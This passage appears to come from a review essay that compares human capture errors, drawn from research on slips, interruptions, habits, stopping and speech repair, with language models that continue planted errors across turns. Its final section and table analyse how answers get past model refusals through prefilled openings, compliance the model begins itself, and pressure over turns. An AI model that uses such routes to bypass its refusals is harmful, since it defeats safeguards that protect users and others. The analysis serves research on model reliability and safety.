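Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found similar effects in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns, had the user repeat the question without correcting those answers, and compared accuracy with that in a fresh conversation. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on problems about shapes and 36% on programming problems. In smaller open models, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

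The models often repeated the exact mistake they had been shown. In a test with four options per question, Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong option ten times. That option then made up between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers, compared with about 33% if the wrong answers had been evenly spread. The researchers had picked the planted options at random, so these weren't necessarily errors the models were inclined to make. Whether a model could answer a question reliably on its own was also a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted answer.

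Words in the assistant's turn sometimes influenced the models more than words in the user's turn. On controversial claims, the models gave the opposite of their usual view less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user stated the opposite view, and to 28% when an earlier assistant turn did. But on the shape and programming problems, a wrong suggestion from the user did slightly more damage than the assistant's own mistakes.

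These experiments involve no attacker, but the researchers still wrote or selected the errors. Each error was also a complete earlier turn, as in Anthropic's full-turn prefill test. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) includes errors that a model made itself. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and began each answer with a running count. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

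Without irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added some before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. On one of the two machines, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong number. The model had lost the count and then continued from the wrong number. Its arithmetic on individual records hardly changed, so the irrelevant text hadn't made it worse at everything.

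Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time. The model was evidently continuing from the last number it could see instead of counting the records again. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, and the reminder came from outside the model, but it shows that an error can persist even when it is easy to correct.

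Reasoning before each reply may make a model less affected by its earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reasoned first were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. They suggest that training for successful results weakens the tendency to continue the context, or that working through each turn afresh reduces the influence of past answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could also reason before replying in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, and its accuracy still fell. The results may differ because the adding task is easier to redo than a difficult problem about shapes. Neither study tests whether reasoning would help a model already halfway through a sentence, because in both the reasoning comes before the reply starts.

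## What is a capture error, and what causes one?

People also tend to carry on with a familiar sequence once it has begun. Norman's explanation of capture errors starts with how someone can drive home, talk to a passenger and listen to the radio at once, usually without going wrong. He examined about 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection, and worked out how people must normally control their actions for these errors to occur.

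### Schemas, activation and triggers

In Norman's theory, a schema is a stored unit of knowledge that directs a familiar action sequence. The schema for driving home is a parent schema, with child schemas for following the route, keeping to a speed, avoiding obstacles and braking, and each child can have children of its own. Norman treats the intention as the highest parent schema, so a practised driver only has to decide to go home. That decision activates the child schemas, which control the details with little further attention except at a few critical points.

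Every schema has an activation value, which measures how ready it is to act, and trigger conditions, which describe the situation in which it should act. The braking schema may be active for the whole journey, but it does nothing until the car in front slows down. The situation doesn't have to match the conditions exactly, and the more active a schema is, the poorer the match can be. Norman allows inexact matches because he couldn't otherwise explain many recorded slips.

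On the trip to the fish store, Norman thinks of the route as the way home plus a deviation, so he has to set up an extra schema for the turn, to be triggered at the right junction. That schema isn't needed for most of the drive, and its activation can fade. If it fades too far, he drives past the junction, because the schemas for the usual route have been active all along and the road ahead matches their conditions perfectly. Apart from missing the turn, he drives competently.

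### Where capture errors belong

Norman sorts slips into three classes, according to the part of this process that fails:

- **Forming the intention.** The person misreads the situation or specifies the action too loosely. Someone who meant to toss a dirty T-shirt into the laundry basket threw it into the toilet, a container of similar shape in a different room.
- **Activating schemas.** An unwanted schema becomes active, or a wanted one loses its activation. Someone counting pages at a copying machine, after playing cards recently, went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King".
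- **Triggering schemas.** An active schema acts at the wrong time or not at all. A runner who was counting steps planned to say good morning to a woman on the path. She said it first, and the runner answered "Thirty-three".

The page counter made a capture error, which belongs to the second class. In a capture error, an unwanted schema becomes active because its sequence is similar to the intended one. The two sequences often share their first steps, as counting pages and counting cards do up to ten. Norman distinguishes capture from two other ways an unwanted schema can become active. Something in the surroundings can activate it, as when a professor standing outside a visitor's room tried to phone the department secretary and dialled the room number. Or one idea can activate another through a strong association, as when a speaker who was picturing one observatory named a different one.

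James Reason, a British psychologist who supplied some of Norman's examples, argued that the more often and more recently a person has successfully used a sequence, the more likely it is to intrude. Intrusion is most likely when the person is thinking about something else. The drive home intrudes because it is frequent, and the playing cards because they were recent. In another of Reason's cases, someone going to get the car out of the garage stopped on the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

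The sight of the boots may have helped cause that slip, which would make it partly a response to the surroundings. Norman expects such overlaps because he thinks most slips have several causes. His own example fits two of his categories. The usual route captured the driver, which was possible because the schema for the turning had lost its activation.

Norman's collection of slips can't show how much frequency or recency matters. He gives no percentages, because people notice and record some slips more readily than others. Testing whether frequent habits are stronger requires experiments, because a daily habit has more chances to intrude than a monthly one and could produce more reports even if it were no stronger.

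### Attention as a supervisor

Norman's theory raises the question of how people override strong habits. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed two levels of control. At the lower level, called contention scheduling, active schemas compete by inhibiting each other, and a schema starts to control action when its activation passes a threshold. At the higher level, a supervisory attention system can strengthen or weaken schemas but can't choose one directly.

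Adding some invented numbers shows roughly how these influences combine, though Norman and Shallice don't give a formula. Suppose that at the junction the schema for staying on the road has an activation of 6 and the schema for turning off has 4. If the driver thinks about the fish store and attention adds 3 to the second schema, its activation rises to 7 and the driver turns. If the driver is thinking about work, the activations remain 6 and 4, and the driver stays on the usual route.

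On this account, people need deliberate attention to plan, fix problems, do new or poorly learned tasks, do dangerous or difficult ones, and overcome a habit or temptation. Other actions can run without it, which is useful because deliberate control is slow and limited, and makes practised movements less smooth. But a person who relies on contention scheduling alone follows whichever schema is strongest, even if it belongs to the wrong routine.

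The theory also covers habits that a person is trying to suppress. To leave out one step of a routine, the person has to keep inhibiting the schema for that step, so a brief lapse is enough to let the step through. One of the two psychologists had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but took one after a moment's inattention. The case of the person with the door chain seems harder for the theory to explain, since they were aware of the error and still didn't stop it.

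Norman and Shallice suppose that a schema, once started, keeps running even if its activation falls. It stops when it reaches its goal, finishes its operations, lacks something it needs, loses a resource to a stronger schema, or is actively switched off. This would explain why a capture error can last for many steps. After a lapse of only a second or two at the junction, the driver can follow the home-route schema for the remaining miles.

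Norman and Shallice cite two kinds of evidence for the supervisor. First, people are slower to respond to a signal at the start or end of a movement than in the middle of one, as expected if attention is needed mainly for starting and stopping. Second, patients with frontal lobe damage behave as if the supervisor were missing. In a card-sorting test, they often keep sorting by the old rule after the examiner tells them it is wrong. They also do badly on the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that spells a different colour. Neither kind of evidence shows what goes wrong when a healthy person is briefly distracted.

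### Two explanations for slips at decision points

Norman and Reason both observed that slips often happen at decision points, where the right next action depends on the goal or on earlier steps and not only on the step just finished. For example, someone making coffee with cream and sugar reaches a decision point after stirring in the cream. The next step is to add sugar, unless they already have, in which case the coffee is ready. They can't tell from the stirring or the look of the cup, so they have to remember whether they added it.

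Norman and Reason explain these slips as missed checks. At a decision point, a person normally briefly checks what they are doing and how far they have got. If they are distracted and skip this check, they act without consulting their record of earlier steps, however good it may be, and the strongest schema determines what they do next.

*Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) offered a different explanation, in which the record itself has deteriorated. Botvinick and Plaut were dissatisfied with theories that store each routine as a separate unit in a hierarchy. Their example is a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two scoops of sugar. A single schema for adding sugar can't produce all three results, while three separate schemas leave out how much the actions have in common.

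They replaced the hierarchy with a small recurrent neural network, in which the internal units receive their own previous state as input along with new information. In simplified form, the network's internal state at step $t$ is

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ describes the object the simulated person is looking at and the object in their hand, $h_{t-1}$ is the internal state one step earlier, and $W$ and $U$ are connection strengths that the network learns. The function $f$ keeps the values within a fixed range. From $h_t$ the network chooses an action, such as picking up a spoon or looking at the sugar bowl. The action changes the simulated scene, which provides the next input. All the network knows about earlier steps is what remains in $h_{t-1}$.

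Botvinick and Plaut trained the network by showing it correct sequences and adjusting its connections whenever it predicted the wrong next action. The coffee task had four versions, in which sugar came before or after cream and from a bowl or a packet. One version had 37 steps. The network also learned to make tea, using the same steps for adding sugar, so it had to learn that the same actions can lead to different next steps. No unit in the network stood for making coffee or adding sugar.

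To simulate distraction, they added random noise to the information that the internal units passed from one step to the next. The effect depended on when they added it. While the network is adding cream, it performs the same actions whether or not the sugar is already in. The difference between these two situations can be measured as a distance,

$$d_t = \lVert h_t^{\text{sugar}} - h_t^{\text{no sugar}} \rVert$$

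which was large at the start and end of adding cream and small in the middle. The network had learned to keep the two situations well apart near the decision points, where the difference mattered, and let them drift closer together in between. Noise in the middle could therefore turn one into the other. The network would go on adding cream correctly and make its mistake several steps later, when it had to decide about the sugar.

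The two explanations predict different times when an interruption should do the most harm. If slips come from missed checks, that time is just before the decision point, when an interruption is most likely to prevent the check. If they come from a degraded record, it is the middle of the preceding subtask.

### Fifty cups of coffee

Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma tested these predictions in 2005 at the University of Pennsylvania. Twenty-two students each made 50 cups of instant coffee in a session of about an hour, and four came back for a second session. The students always added the coffee first but had to vary the order of the cream and sugar. In 80% of the trials, an experimenter called "Freeze!" and held up a card with a subtraction problem about money. The student put everything down, solved the problem aloud, wrote down the answer and returned to the coffee.

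The interruption came either midway through adding the second or third ingredient, just after the student had poured it in, or at the end, just after they had stirred. Two people watched the videotapes for errors at the next decision point, such as reaching for the sugar a second time or handing over a cup without it. They also counted reaches that the student began and then corrected.

| Timing of the interruption | Errors at the next decision point | Error rate |
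|---|---|---|
| Middle of a subtask | 19 | 4.0% |
| End of a subtask | 4 | 0.9% |
| No interruption | 0 | 0% |

Of the 13 sessions with at least one error, 11 had a higher error rate after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. Students sometimes forgot to stir after these interruptions, and missing that step might have confused them about what came next. But in the sessions that contained errors, the difference grew to 4.9% against 0.5% when the researchers removed all trials with a stirring error.

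This is good evidence that a record of earlier steps can deteriorate before a person needs it. The missed-check theory doesn't obviously predict that a distraction that is over by the time of the decision would do more harm than one immediately before it. But the experiment doesn't show that checks are unimportant. Five of the 23 errors were reaches that the student corrected, so something was still monitoring the action.

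The missed-check theory may still hold. A student interrupted after stirring returned to the task exactly at a decision point and had to work out what to do next, so the interruption may have prompted the check it was supposed to prevent. A student interrupted after pouring could pick up the spoon, stir, and reach the decision point without that prompt.

The numbers are also small. The students made 270 cups without interruption, and an error rate of 0.9% would produce only two or three errors in that many, so the absence of errors there doesn't show that an interruption at the end of a subtask did any harm. Most errors came in the first half of a session, when the students had less practice at making coffee while someone shouted at them.

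### Can a degraded record produce capture?

The experiment tested slips at decision points in general. The students varied the order of the ingredients, so the experiment didn't set a strong habit against a weaker intention, and leaving out sugar or adding it twice isn't a clear case of capture.

The recurrent network does suggest how capture could occur, though. In the 2002 manuscript of their paper, Botvinick and Plaut pointed out that the actions just before a capture error often explain how the person got into the wrong sequence. Counting up to ten led to the jack, and taking off clothes led to bed. They argued that hierarchical models have trouble with this because their record of context doesn't depend directly on recent actions, as a recurrent network's does. If noise weakens the information that distinguishes dressing for dinner from going to bed, the network still represents taking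 off clothes in a bedroom, so it continues with the actions for going to bed.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, who had built a hierarchical model of coffee making, went further and argued that all the network's errors are in effect capture errors. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* explains that the tea task never includes cream, so tea making has captured the network when it leaves cream out of coffee, and coffee making has captured it when it adds cream to tea. At low to moderate levels of damage, omissions were the most common error in coffee and intrusions the most common in tea, as this explanation would predict. Disturbing the record of context, cutting or disturbing connections, and removing units gave similar results.

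The argument simplifies the mechanism but broadens the term "capture error". Norman would normally classify a skipped step as a loss of activation. He also requires the capturing sequence to be more frequent or better learned, whereas in the network the sequence for either drink can capture the other. A theory that treats every error as capture doesn't explain why some slips feel like a habit taking over and others feel like forgetting what one was doing.

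### Interruptions of a few seconds

Errors in familiar tasks are rare. The coffee experiment produced 23 in more than a thousand cups. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick designed a task that produces many more. It has seven steps, which follow the order of the letters in UNRAVEL and then repeat. At each step, the participant answers a different question about a display of a letter and a number. For U, the participant says whether a character is underlined or in italics, and for N, whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet. Every display can be used for every step, so participants have to remember which step comes next.

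About every six steps, the display disappeared and participants had to type a few characters. When they had to type four, the interruption lasted an average of 4.4 seconds. Participants performed the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately after the interruption, compared with 1.8% in later steps. When they had to type two, the interruption averaged 2.8 seconds and the error rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The experiments, published in 2014, involved 300 students, so these rates are much more reliable than those for coffee.

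Altmann and colleagues could also tell what kind of mistake people had made, because each step had its own pair of answers. Interruptions made participants lose their place but didn't increase wrong answers to the right question, which is hard to explain as a general lapse of attention. Time alone can't explain why participants lost their place either, since the shorter interruption took about as long as an ordinary step. The researchers think the current focus of attention helps keep related information active, and that even a brief shift of focus cuts off this support.

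Interruptions also changed the kind of error people made. Ordinarily, people were more likely to skip one step than to repeat the last one. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat it. The shorter interruptions had a similar but less clear effect. This suggests that people who lose their place tend to go back to the last step they remember doing, or fail to register that they have done it.

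These interruptions doubled or tripled the errors even though they always came between steps, while interruptions at the end of a coffee subtask did little harm. One possible reason is that every step of UNRAVEL ends at a decision point, where the sequence is the only guide to the next step, while someone making coffee faces such a decision only once every several actions. The results show that the safest moment to interrupt someone depends on the task.

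### Setting an old response against a new intention

Several laboratories have tried to produce capture more directly, by teaching people a response and then making it wrong. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) began with a slip that psychologists sometimes see during routine testing. Participants had a minute to say words beginning with P and then a minute to name animals. Of 52 people, four named an animal beginning with P and then went back to saying P words that weren't animals. Three of them showed signs of frontal-lobe problems, but the fourth was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer who volunteered as a control.

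An answer that fits both the old rule and the new one may therefore bring the old rule back. To test this, Roca and colleagues read short lists to 101 healthy adults, who first repeated digits in order, then repeated digits backwards, and later rearranged mixtures of letters and digits. Some lists had the same answer under the current rule and the previous one. For example, 2-8-8-2 reads the same in both directions. The researchers expected more errors on the list that followed one of these, and found them when the lists had four items but not two.

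But the participants hadn't gone back to the old rule. Four items have 24 possible orders, so the researchers could check whether a wrong answer matched the previous rule. Such matches were very rare, and they were no more common after a list that fitted both rules. The increase in errors came from other wrong orders, and in one of the tasks it appeared one list later than the researchers had predicted. In healthy people, then, reviving an old rule seems to interfere with the current one without replacing it. However, the participants had practised the old rule only briefly, and a habit of many years might behave differently.

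Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, used time pressure to give old responses an advantage. Participants learned to open boxes by pressing a left or right button. Each box had one fruit on the outside and another inside, and opening it correctly earned points. After 144 training trials, each block began with a screen showing the six fruits that could be inside, two of them crossed out in red. Opening a box that held a crossed-out fruit now lost them points. Participants saw only the fruit on the outside and had 1.5 seconds to press a button or leave the box alone.

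A press for a crossed-out fruit counted as a slip. The idea is that the picture on the box activates the practised response directly, while the person needs more time to remember what is inside and whether they still want it. The 23 participants in the analysis made a median of five slips in 72 opportunities, or about 7%. One person made a single slip and another made 47. Brain scans showed more activity during slips than during correct presses in several areas, including the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements.

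Scans of this kind can't show whether an area causes slips. To test this, Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018, *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*) used 40 seconds of magnetic pulses to reduce activity in a region at the lower side of the right prefrontal cortex, then gave participants a similar fruit task. These participants made about twice as many slips as those who received sham pulses, pulses meant to increase activity, or no pulses.

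The stimulation didn't affect how well people learned the task or how fast they responded, so the extra slips weren't simply due to poor learning or haste. The slips weren't random either, since in every group at least 83% of them were presses of the button that had been correct in training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result supports Norman and Shallice's general idea that weakening control lets a practised response through. But this region also helps people hold back actions, so the pulses may have weakened people's ability to stop themselves instead of shifting control from goals to habits. The stimulation pattern meant to increase activity didn't reduce slips.

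### Do these tasks measure everyday habits?

Watson and colleagues compare a slip in the fruit task to setting off for a new office and driving to the old one instead. The comparison holds only if the button presses had become habits, and there are reasons to doubt that they had.

The training is very short, with participants seeing each of the six boxes 24 times in one sitting. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* (Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit, 2018) cites research in which everyday habits took from a couple of weeks to more than half a year to reach full strength, as judged by the people who had them. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their training is brief, and rely on time pressure to make the learned response more likely.

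Another problem for the theory is that participants in Watson and colleagues' experiment took longer over slips than over correct presses. If a slip is an automatic response that gets ahead of a slower judgement, it should be quick. A conflict between the habit and the goal could have slowed participants down, but so could difficulty remembering whether the fruit in the box had a cross through it.

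A participant can fail the test because of a strong habit, a weak grasp of what each box contains, a poor memory for the crosses, or difficulty holding back a press. Watson and colleagues say that the number of slips doesn't show whether habits are unusually strong or deliberate control is weak. They excluded two people who had misunderstood the instructions and pressed for everything, but someone who only partly misunderstood would have stayed in the data and appeared to be acting out of habit. In Bogdanov and colleagues' study, people's knowledge of the links between fruits and buttons also predicted how often they slipped, although the effect of the stimulation remained when the researchers controlled for that knowledge.

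To separate some of these causes, Linnebank and colleagues used a second test that put the red crosses on the fruits outside the boxes instead of those inside. Participants still had to remember the crosses and hold back some presses, but no longer had to work out what was in the box. Someone who does badly on both tests probably has trouble with memory or stopping. The second test makes scores easier to interpret, but the habits being tested still come from an hour's practice and are not long-standing.

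Researchers have nevertheless used the task to argue that some people are generally more prone to habits than others. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, Tourette syndrome or cocaine addiction have performed worse on it than comparison groups. These differences are real, but any of the causes above could produce them. Linnebank and colleagues wrote that a general tendency towards habit was still far from established as a stable trait, because researchers did not yet know whether it lasted over time and carried over between settings.

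For comparison with the laboratory task, participants formed an everyday habit. They put a coloured cover on their front-door key and a different one on a dummy key beside it. They used the keys for three or six weeks, then swapped the covers and kept a diary for four days. Each time they came home, they recorded whether they had taken the right key at once, hesitated, picked up the dummy or tried to put it in the lock. A person who picks up the dummy is trying to open the door in the way that worked before the swap. The laboratory task leaves much of this out, since its error is pressing a button when the right response is to do nothing. Picking up the dummy key is much closer to driving past the fish store.

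## How do people notice and stop an action already under way?

A person who picks up the dummy key may put it down again before it reaches the lock. Many of the slips Norman collected ended this way. One person stopped just before pouring tea into an open tomato can next to the cup. Others noticed a slip just before they made it, but too late to prevent the first part.

Norman concluded that people must have a way of monitoring their behaviour that is separate from whatever selects and carries out the action. To catch an error, the monitor also needs a detectable difference between what the person expected and what happened. Omissions often produce no such difference. Someone who forgets to post a letter has done nothing unusual that might draw their attention, and if they have forgotten the intention too, an onlooker can't spot the error either.

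### Comparing an intention with a movement

Norman saw a difficulty with this account because people's intentions are much more abstract than their movements. A driver going home moves the right hand down and the left hand up to turn the steering wheel, but these movements alone don't show whether the car is going to the right place. Speech has the same problem, because the intention is an idea and the result is a series of sounds. To compare the two, speakers would have to work out which words they had said and then what those words meant.

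Norman's proposed solution was that people have many monitors, each comparing intention and result at its own level. In speech, one might check loudness and pitch, another the choice of word, and another the meaning. A monitor working properly at one level can therefore miss an error at another. In one of Norman's cases, a van driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked them to adjust the window. The passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the same request several times. Norman attributes this to the driver checking the pronunciation of "window", which was correct.

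None of these monitors can detect a mistake in the intention itself, because they check actions against that intention, so the physician with the wrong formula would not notice the error.

Most collections of slips don't record whether the person caught the error, so they can't show how often people do. Typing gives better evidence that people can monitor their own movements. *What is left after an error?* (Foerster, Moeller and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments and reports that skilled typists are very good at detecting and correcting errors, even with their hands covered and the text out of sight. Typists sometimes make one or two more correct keystrokes before they pause to signal an error.

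Seeing the result still helps people correct their errors. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment by Nozari and Pinet in which 17 people typed words from dictation. When they couldn't see the text, they still detected their errors but found it much harder to correct them.

### A race between acting and stopping

A person who notices an error also needs enough time to stop. Psychologists study this with the stop-signal task, in which people press a left or right key as quickly as they can when an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a tone or other signal soon after the arrow means they should not press. The later the signal comes, the more often they press anyway.

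Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the standard explanation in 1984. As Teichert and Ferrera (2015), in *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, explain, the model treats the task as a race between two independent processes. The arrow starts one process, which leads to the key press, and the stop signal starts another, which cancels it. The action escapes if it finishes first:

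$$T_{\text{go}} < D + T_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $T_{\text{go}}$ is the time from the arrow to the press, $D$ is the delay between the arrow and the stop signal, and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time it takes to stop.

Suppose that a person's action times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 100 ms. The stop signal comes at 250 ms and stopping takes 200 ms, so the stopping process finishes at 450 ms. Any action that would have taken less than 450 ms escapes. That is half a standard deviation below the mean, and the share of a normal distribution below that point is

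$$P(\text{escape}) = \Phi\left(\frac{250 + 200 - 500}{100}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 31% of actions escape. If the signal comes 100 ms earlier, only about 7% do, and if it comes 100 ms later, about 69% do. The person is equally good at stopping in all three cases.

Researchers can't time a successful stop directly because there is no key press to measure, so they calculate the stopping time from how often people fail to stop. If people fail to stop 31% of their actions, researchers find the time by which 31% of ordinary actions have finished (450 ms here) and subtract the stop signal's delay (250 ms), which gives a stopping time of 200 ms.

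The model also predicts that actions that escape will be faster than average, because slower ones get cancelled. In the example, they would average about 386 ms. *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought* reports a difference in the predicted direction. Ordinary responses averaged 601 ms and those that escaped averaged 557 ms, with an estimated stopping time of 348 ms.

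People can sometimes stop a movement after it has begun. *Looking before you leap* divides a response at a point of no return, after which the person can't cancel it. The action goes ahead if it reaches this point before the stopping process finishes. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) found such a point in the force that people applied to a sensor. People sometimes halted the movement after the force began to change, but once the force fell below a threshold, the movement went ahead.

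People seem able to cancel a movement until shortly before it starts, even when they decide for themselves when to move. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a study in which people could cancel a movement after the brain activity that precedes it had begun, as long as the stop signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement started. This limit probably varies from one occasion to the next.

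The assumption that going and stopping are independent works best when every signal means "stop". *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* reports that the two processes interfere with each other when people must first decide whether a signal means "stop". This matters for everyday slips because a driver who misses a turning gets no signal and has to notice the error, which takes time and may compete with the driving for attention. The 200 to 350 ms in these examples covers only the time after a clear signal.

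Slow stopping can't explain every slip that continues, though. The person with the door chain had much longer than a third of a second to stop, and the race model doesn't account for someone who notices an error in time to stop but carries on.

### Halting a practised sequence

A capture error usually involves a whole sequence of movements, so it matters whether people can stop partway through one. Psychologists have often described automatic behaviour as ballistic, meaning that once it starts, it runs to the end. Cohen (2008) points to Logan's 1982 study of expert typists as evidence against this. John (1993) describes the study in detail in *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing*.

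In the first of Logan's three experiments, typists saw a word of three, five or seven letters and began typing it. On some trials, a tone signaled them to stop between half a second and just under a second after the word appeared. If they typed each word as a single unit, they should have typed more letters after the tone when the word was longer, and fewer when the tone came later, because less of the word would have remained. Neither happened with five- and seven-letter words. In the other two experiments, the typist's own keystrokes triggered the tone at chosen points in a word or sentence.

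John also built a model of typing and used it to predict how far the typists would get. The table gives the average number of keystrokes after the tone.

| Task | Logan's typists | John's model |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, tone at a set time | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Single words, tone after a chosen keystroke | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Sentences, tone after a chosen keystroke | 2.16 | 2.08 |

The typists stopped within about two keystrokes of the tone, usually in the middle of a word. In John's model, the mind sends a separate command for each keystroke and can't take a command back. One or two more commands go out during the fraction of a second the typist needs to hear and recognise the tone, but the typist can still withhold all the later ones.

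Typists prepare much more text than this. Salthouse (1985) asked 29 typists to copy text from a screen, then blanked it without warning and told them to keep typing for as long as they were confident of what the text had said. They typed about 13 more characters on average, and often finished on a complete word. A typist who has read two or three words ahead can therefore still abandon nearly all of them, and typists seem to finish the word when they have no reason to stop sooner.

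The word "the" may be an exception. When the tone came just before it, Logan's typists tended to type the whole word and the space after it. Logan suggested that people type "the" so often that it has become ballistic, meaning that it runs to completion once started. If so, the most practised sequences would be the hardest to stop.

John's explanation is based on alternating hands rather than habit. The typist switches hands with each keystroke of "the" and the following space, so the mind can send the command for one hand while the other is still moving. All four commands may have gone out by the time the typist recognises the tone. John expects the same of "and", but that word is also common, so testing it wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations. A common word typed with one hand, such as "was", would be a better test.

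Teichert and Ferrera adapted Logan's method to measure how much stopping times vary. Six people pressed keys in any order, about 30 ms apart, until a tone told them to stop. The short gaps between presses made it possible to measure more precisely when the stopping process finished. People took a little less time to stop than to start, but their stopping times varied slightly more. Someone who usually stops in time may therefore fail when they are slower to stop, even if the action and the signal are the same.

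These experiments make it unlikely that a capture error continues because a practised sequence can't be stopped. But the typists knew a tone might come and were ready for it. A driver thinking about work isn't prepared to stop in this way, and the experiments can't show how soon the driver would notice the error.

### How speakers correct themselves

Speech is the closest human case to a model's answer, because speakers produce words in order, can't take back the ones already spoken, and aren't told when to stop. In 1983 the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed, from a study of spontaneous corrections, that speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble. They then work out the correction, often while filling the gap with a sound such as "uh".

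In one correction from Norman's collection, a speaker talking about a takeaway restaurant broke off partway through "Japanese" and said "Mexican" instead. Another speaker said that it was time someone cleaned up his office, and after finishing the sentence changed "office" to "desk" and then to "room". Levelt's rule implies that the second speaker noticed the error late, but the words alone are also consistent with a speaker who noticed it early and kept talking.

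The length of the pause before a correction helps distinguish these possibilities. If speakers stop immediately and then plan the correction, a correction that needs more planning should follow a longer pause. If they keep talking while they plan, they can do much of the planning before they stop. Mandana Seyfeddinipur, Sotaro Kita and Peter Indefrey compared minor corrections, such as a single wrong sound, with major ones, such as starting the sentence again. In 2008, they concluded from 448 corrections that speakers interrupt themselves when they are ready to resume, rather than when they first detect the problem.

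On this view, speakers accept a few more wrong words in exchange for a shorter silence. This is compatible with the results from typing, because Logan's typists were told to stop at once and didn't have to continue afterwards, while a speaker in conversation has to replace the abandoned words. Speakers may be able to stop within a fraction of a second but choose to keep talking until they have a better continuation.

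### What an error leaves behind

People tend to slow down after making an error, but their accuracy often stays the same or even falls. This fits poorly with the traditional explanation that they slow down because they become more careful. *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (Adkins, Zhang and Lee, 2024) tested whether errors make the next action worse by controlling how long people had to prepare it.

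Participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. They always had to respond two seconds after a trial began, but the symbol could appear at any time during those two seconds. Sometimes they had to guess, and sometimes they had far more time than they needed. Adkins and colleagues described the chance of a correct response after a preparation time $t$ as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \beta\,\Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \alpha\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

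The first term covers responses the person has had time to prepare, and the second covers guesses. Preparation time has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a guess is right with probability $\alpha$. The important quantity is $\beta$, the probability that someone who has prepared the right response makes it; failing to do so is a slip.

In the first experiment, preparation took about 523 ms on average, and an error on the previous trial didn't measurably change this. But with more than a second to prepare, people were less accurate after an error than after a correct response, and the estimate of $\beta$ fell from 97% to 96%. In another experiment, where the next trial began immediately, $\beta$ fell from 96% to 91%. Accuracy was still lower after an error when the researchers left two seconds between trials, so being briefly flustered probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

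Adkins and colleagues suggest that people slow down to compensate for this impairment. The effect is small, and a longer lapse of attention could produce two errors in a row without the first causing the second. But the slips after an error tended to repeat the previous mistake, which a general lapse explains less easily.

The response a person meant to make also leaves a trace in memory. *Goal-Based Binding of Irrelevant Stimulus Features for Action Slips* (Foerster, Rothermund and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who swerves around an obstacle and turns on the windscreen wipers instead of the indicator. Their account predicts that the driver's memory will link the obstacle to the indicator lever, even though the driver pulled the other one, and that the next obstacle will make the right action slightly easier.

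They tested this by having people sort six letters with two keys, with at most 600 ms for each letter. Each letter appeared on a yellow or blue patch that had nothing to do with the task. If people link what they see to the response they intended, a repeated colour should favour that response on the next trial, even after an error. Response times showed this pattern, with no significant difference between trials after errors and trials after correct responses. The colour mattered because no rule linked it to a key, whereas an effect of repeating the letter might only show that people had mentally rehearsed the rule they had just broken.

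The differences were only a few milliseconds, and they didn't prevent further errors. Participants pressed the wrong key on about 17.3% of trials after an error, compared with 15.6% after a correct response.

In later experiments, Foerster and colleagues found that people linked the letters to the intended responses about equally strongly whether or not a message told them they had made an error. They apparently didn't need the message to know what they should have done. But the wrong response also remained more readily available than a neutral alternative, which may be why people sometimes repeat a mistake they have just noticed.

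## Is a failed refusal a capture error?

No published study appears to have directly compared failed refusals with capture errors. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024), a survey of how AI may change the design of equipment for people, applies the categories of slip, lapse and mistake to people who use AI systems, not to the systems themselves. The comparison therefore has to start from Norman's definitions, which suggest five tests. The table applies them to the three ways an answer can get past a refusal.

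| Test | Supplied opening | Self-begun compliance | Pressure over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a contrary intention at the time? | Doubtful: the model registers harm, but the refusing state doesn't form | Partly: refusal may have been the likelier opening | Doubtful: the tendency to refuse may have weakened |
| Was the intruding sequence better practised? | Only in a general sense | Only in a general sense | Only in a general sense |
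| Did the two share an opening and part at a decision point? | No: the answer starts beyond that point | No: they differ from the first words | Yes: the early replies are harmless |
| Did control lapse? | No sign of it | No: an unlikely token is enough | Possibly: earlier instructions lose influence |
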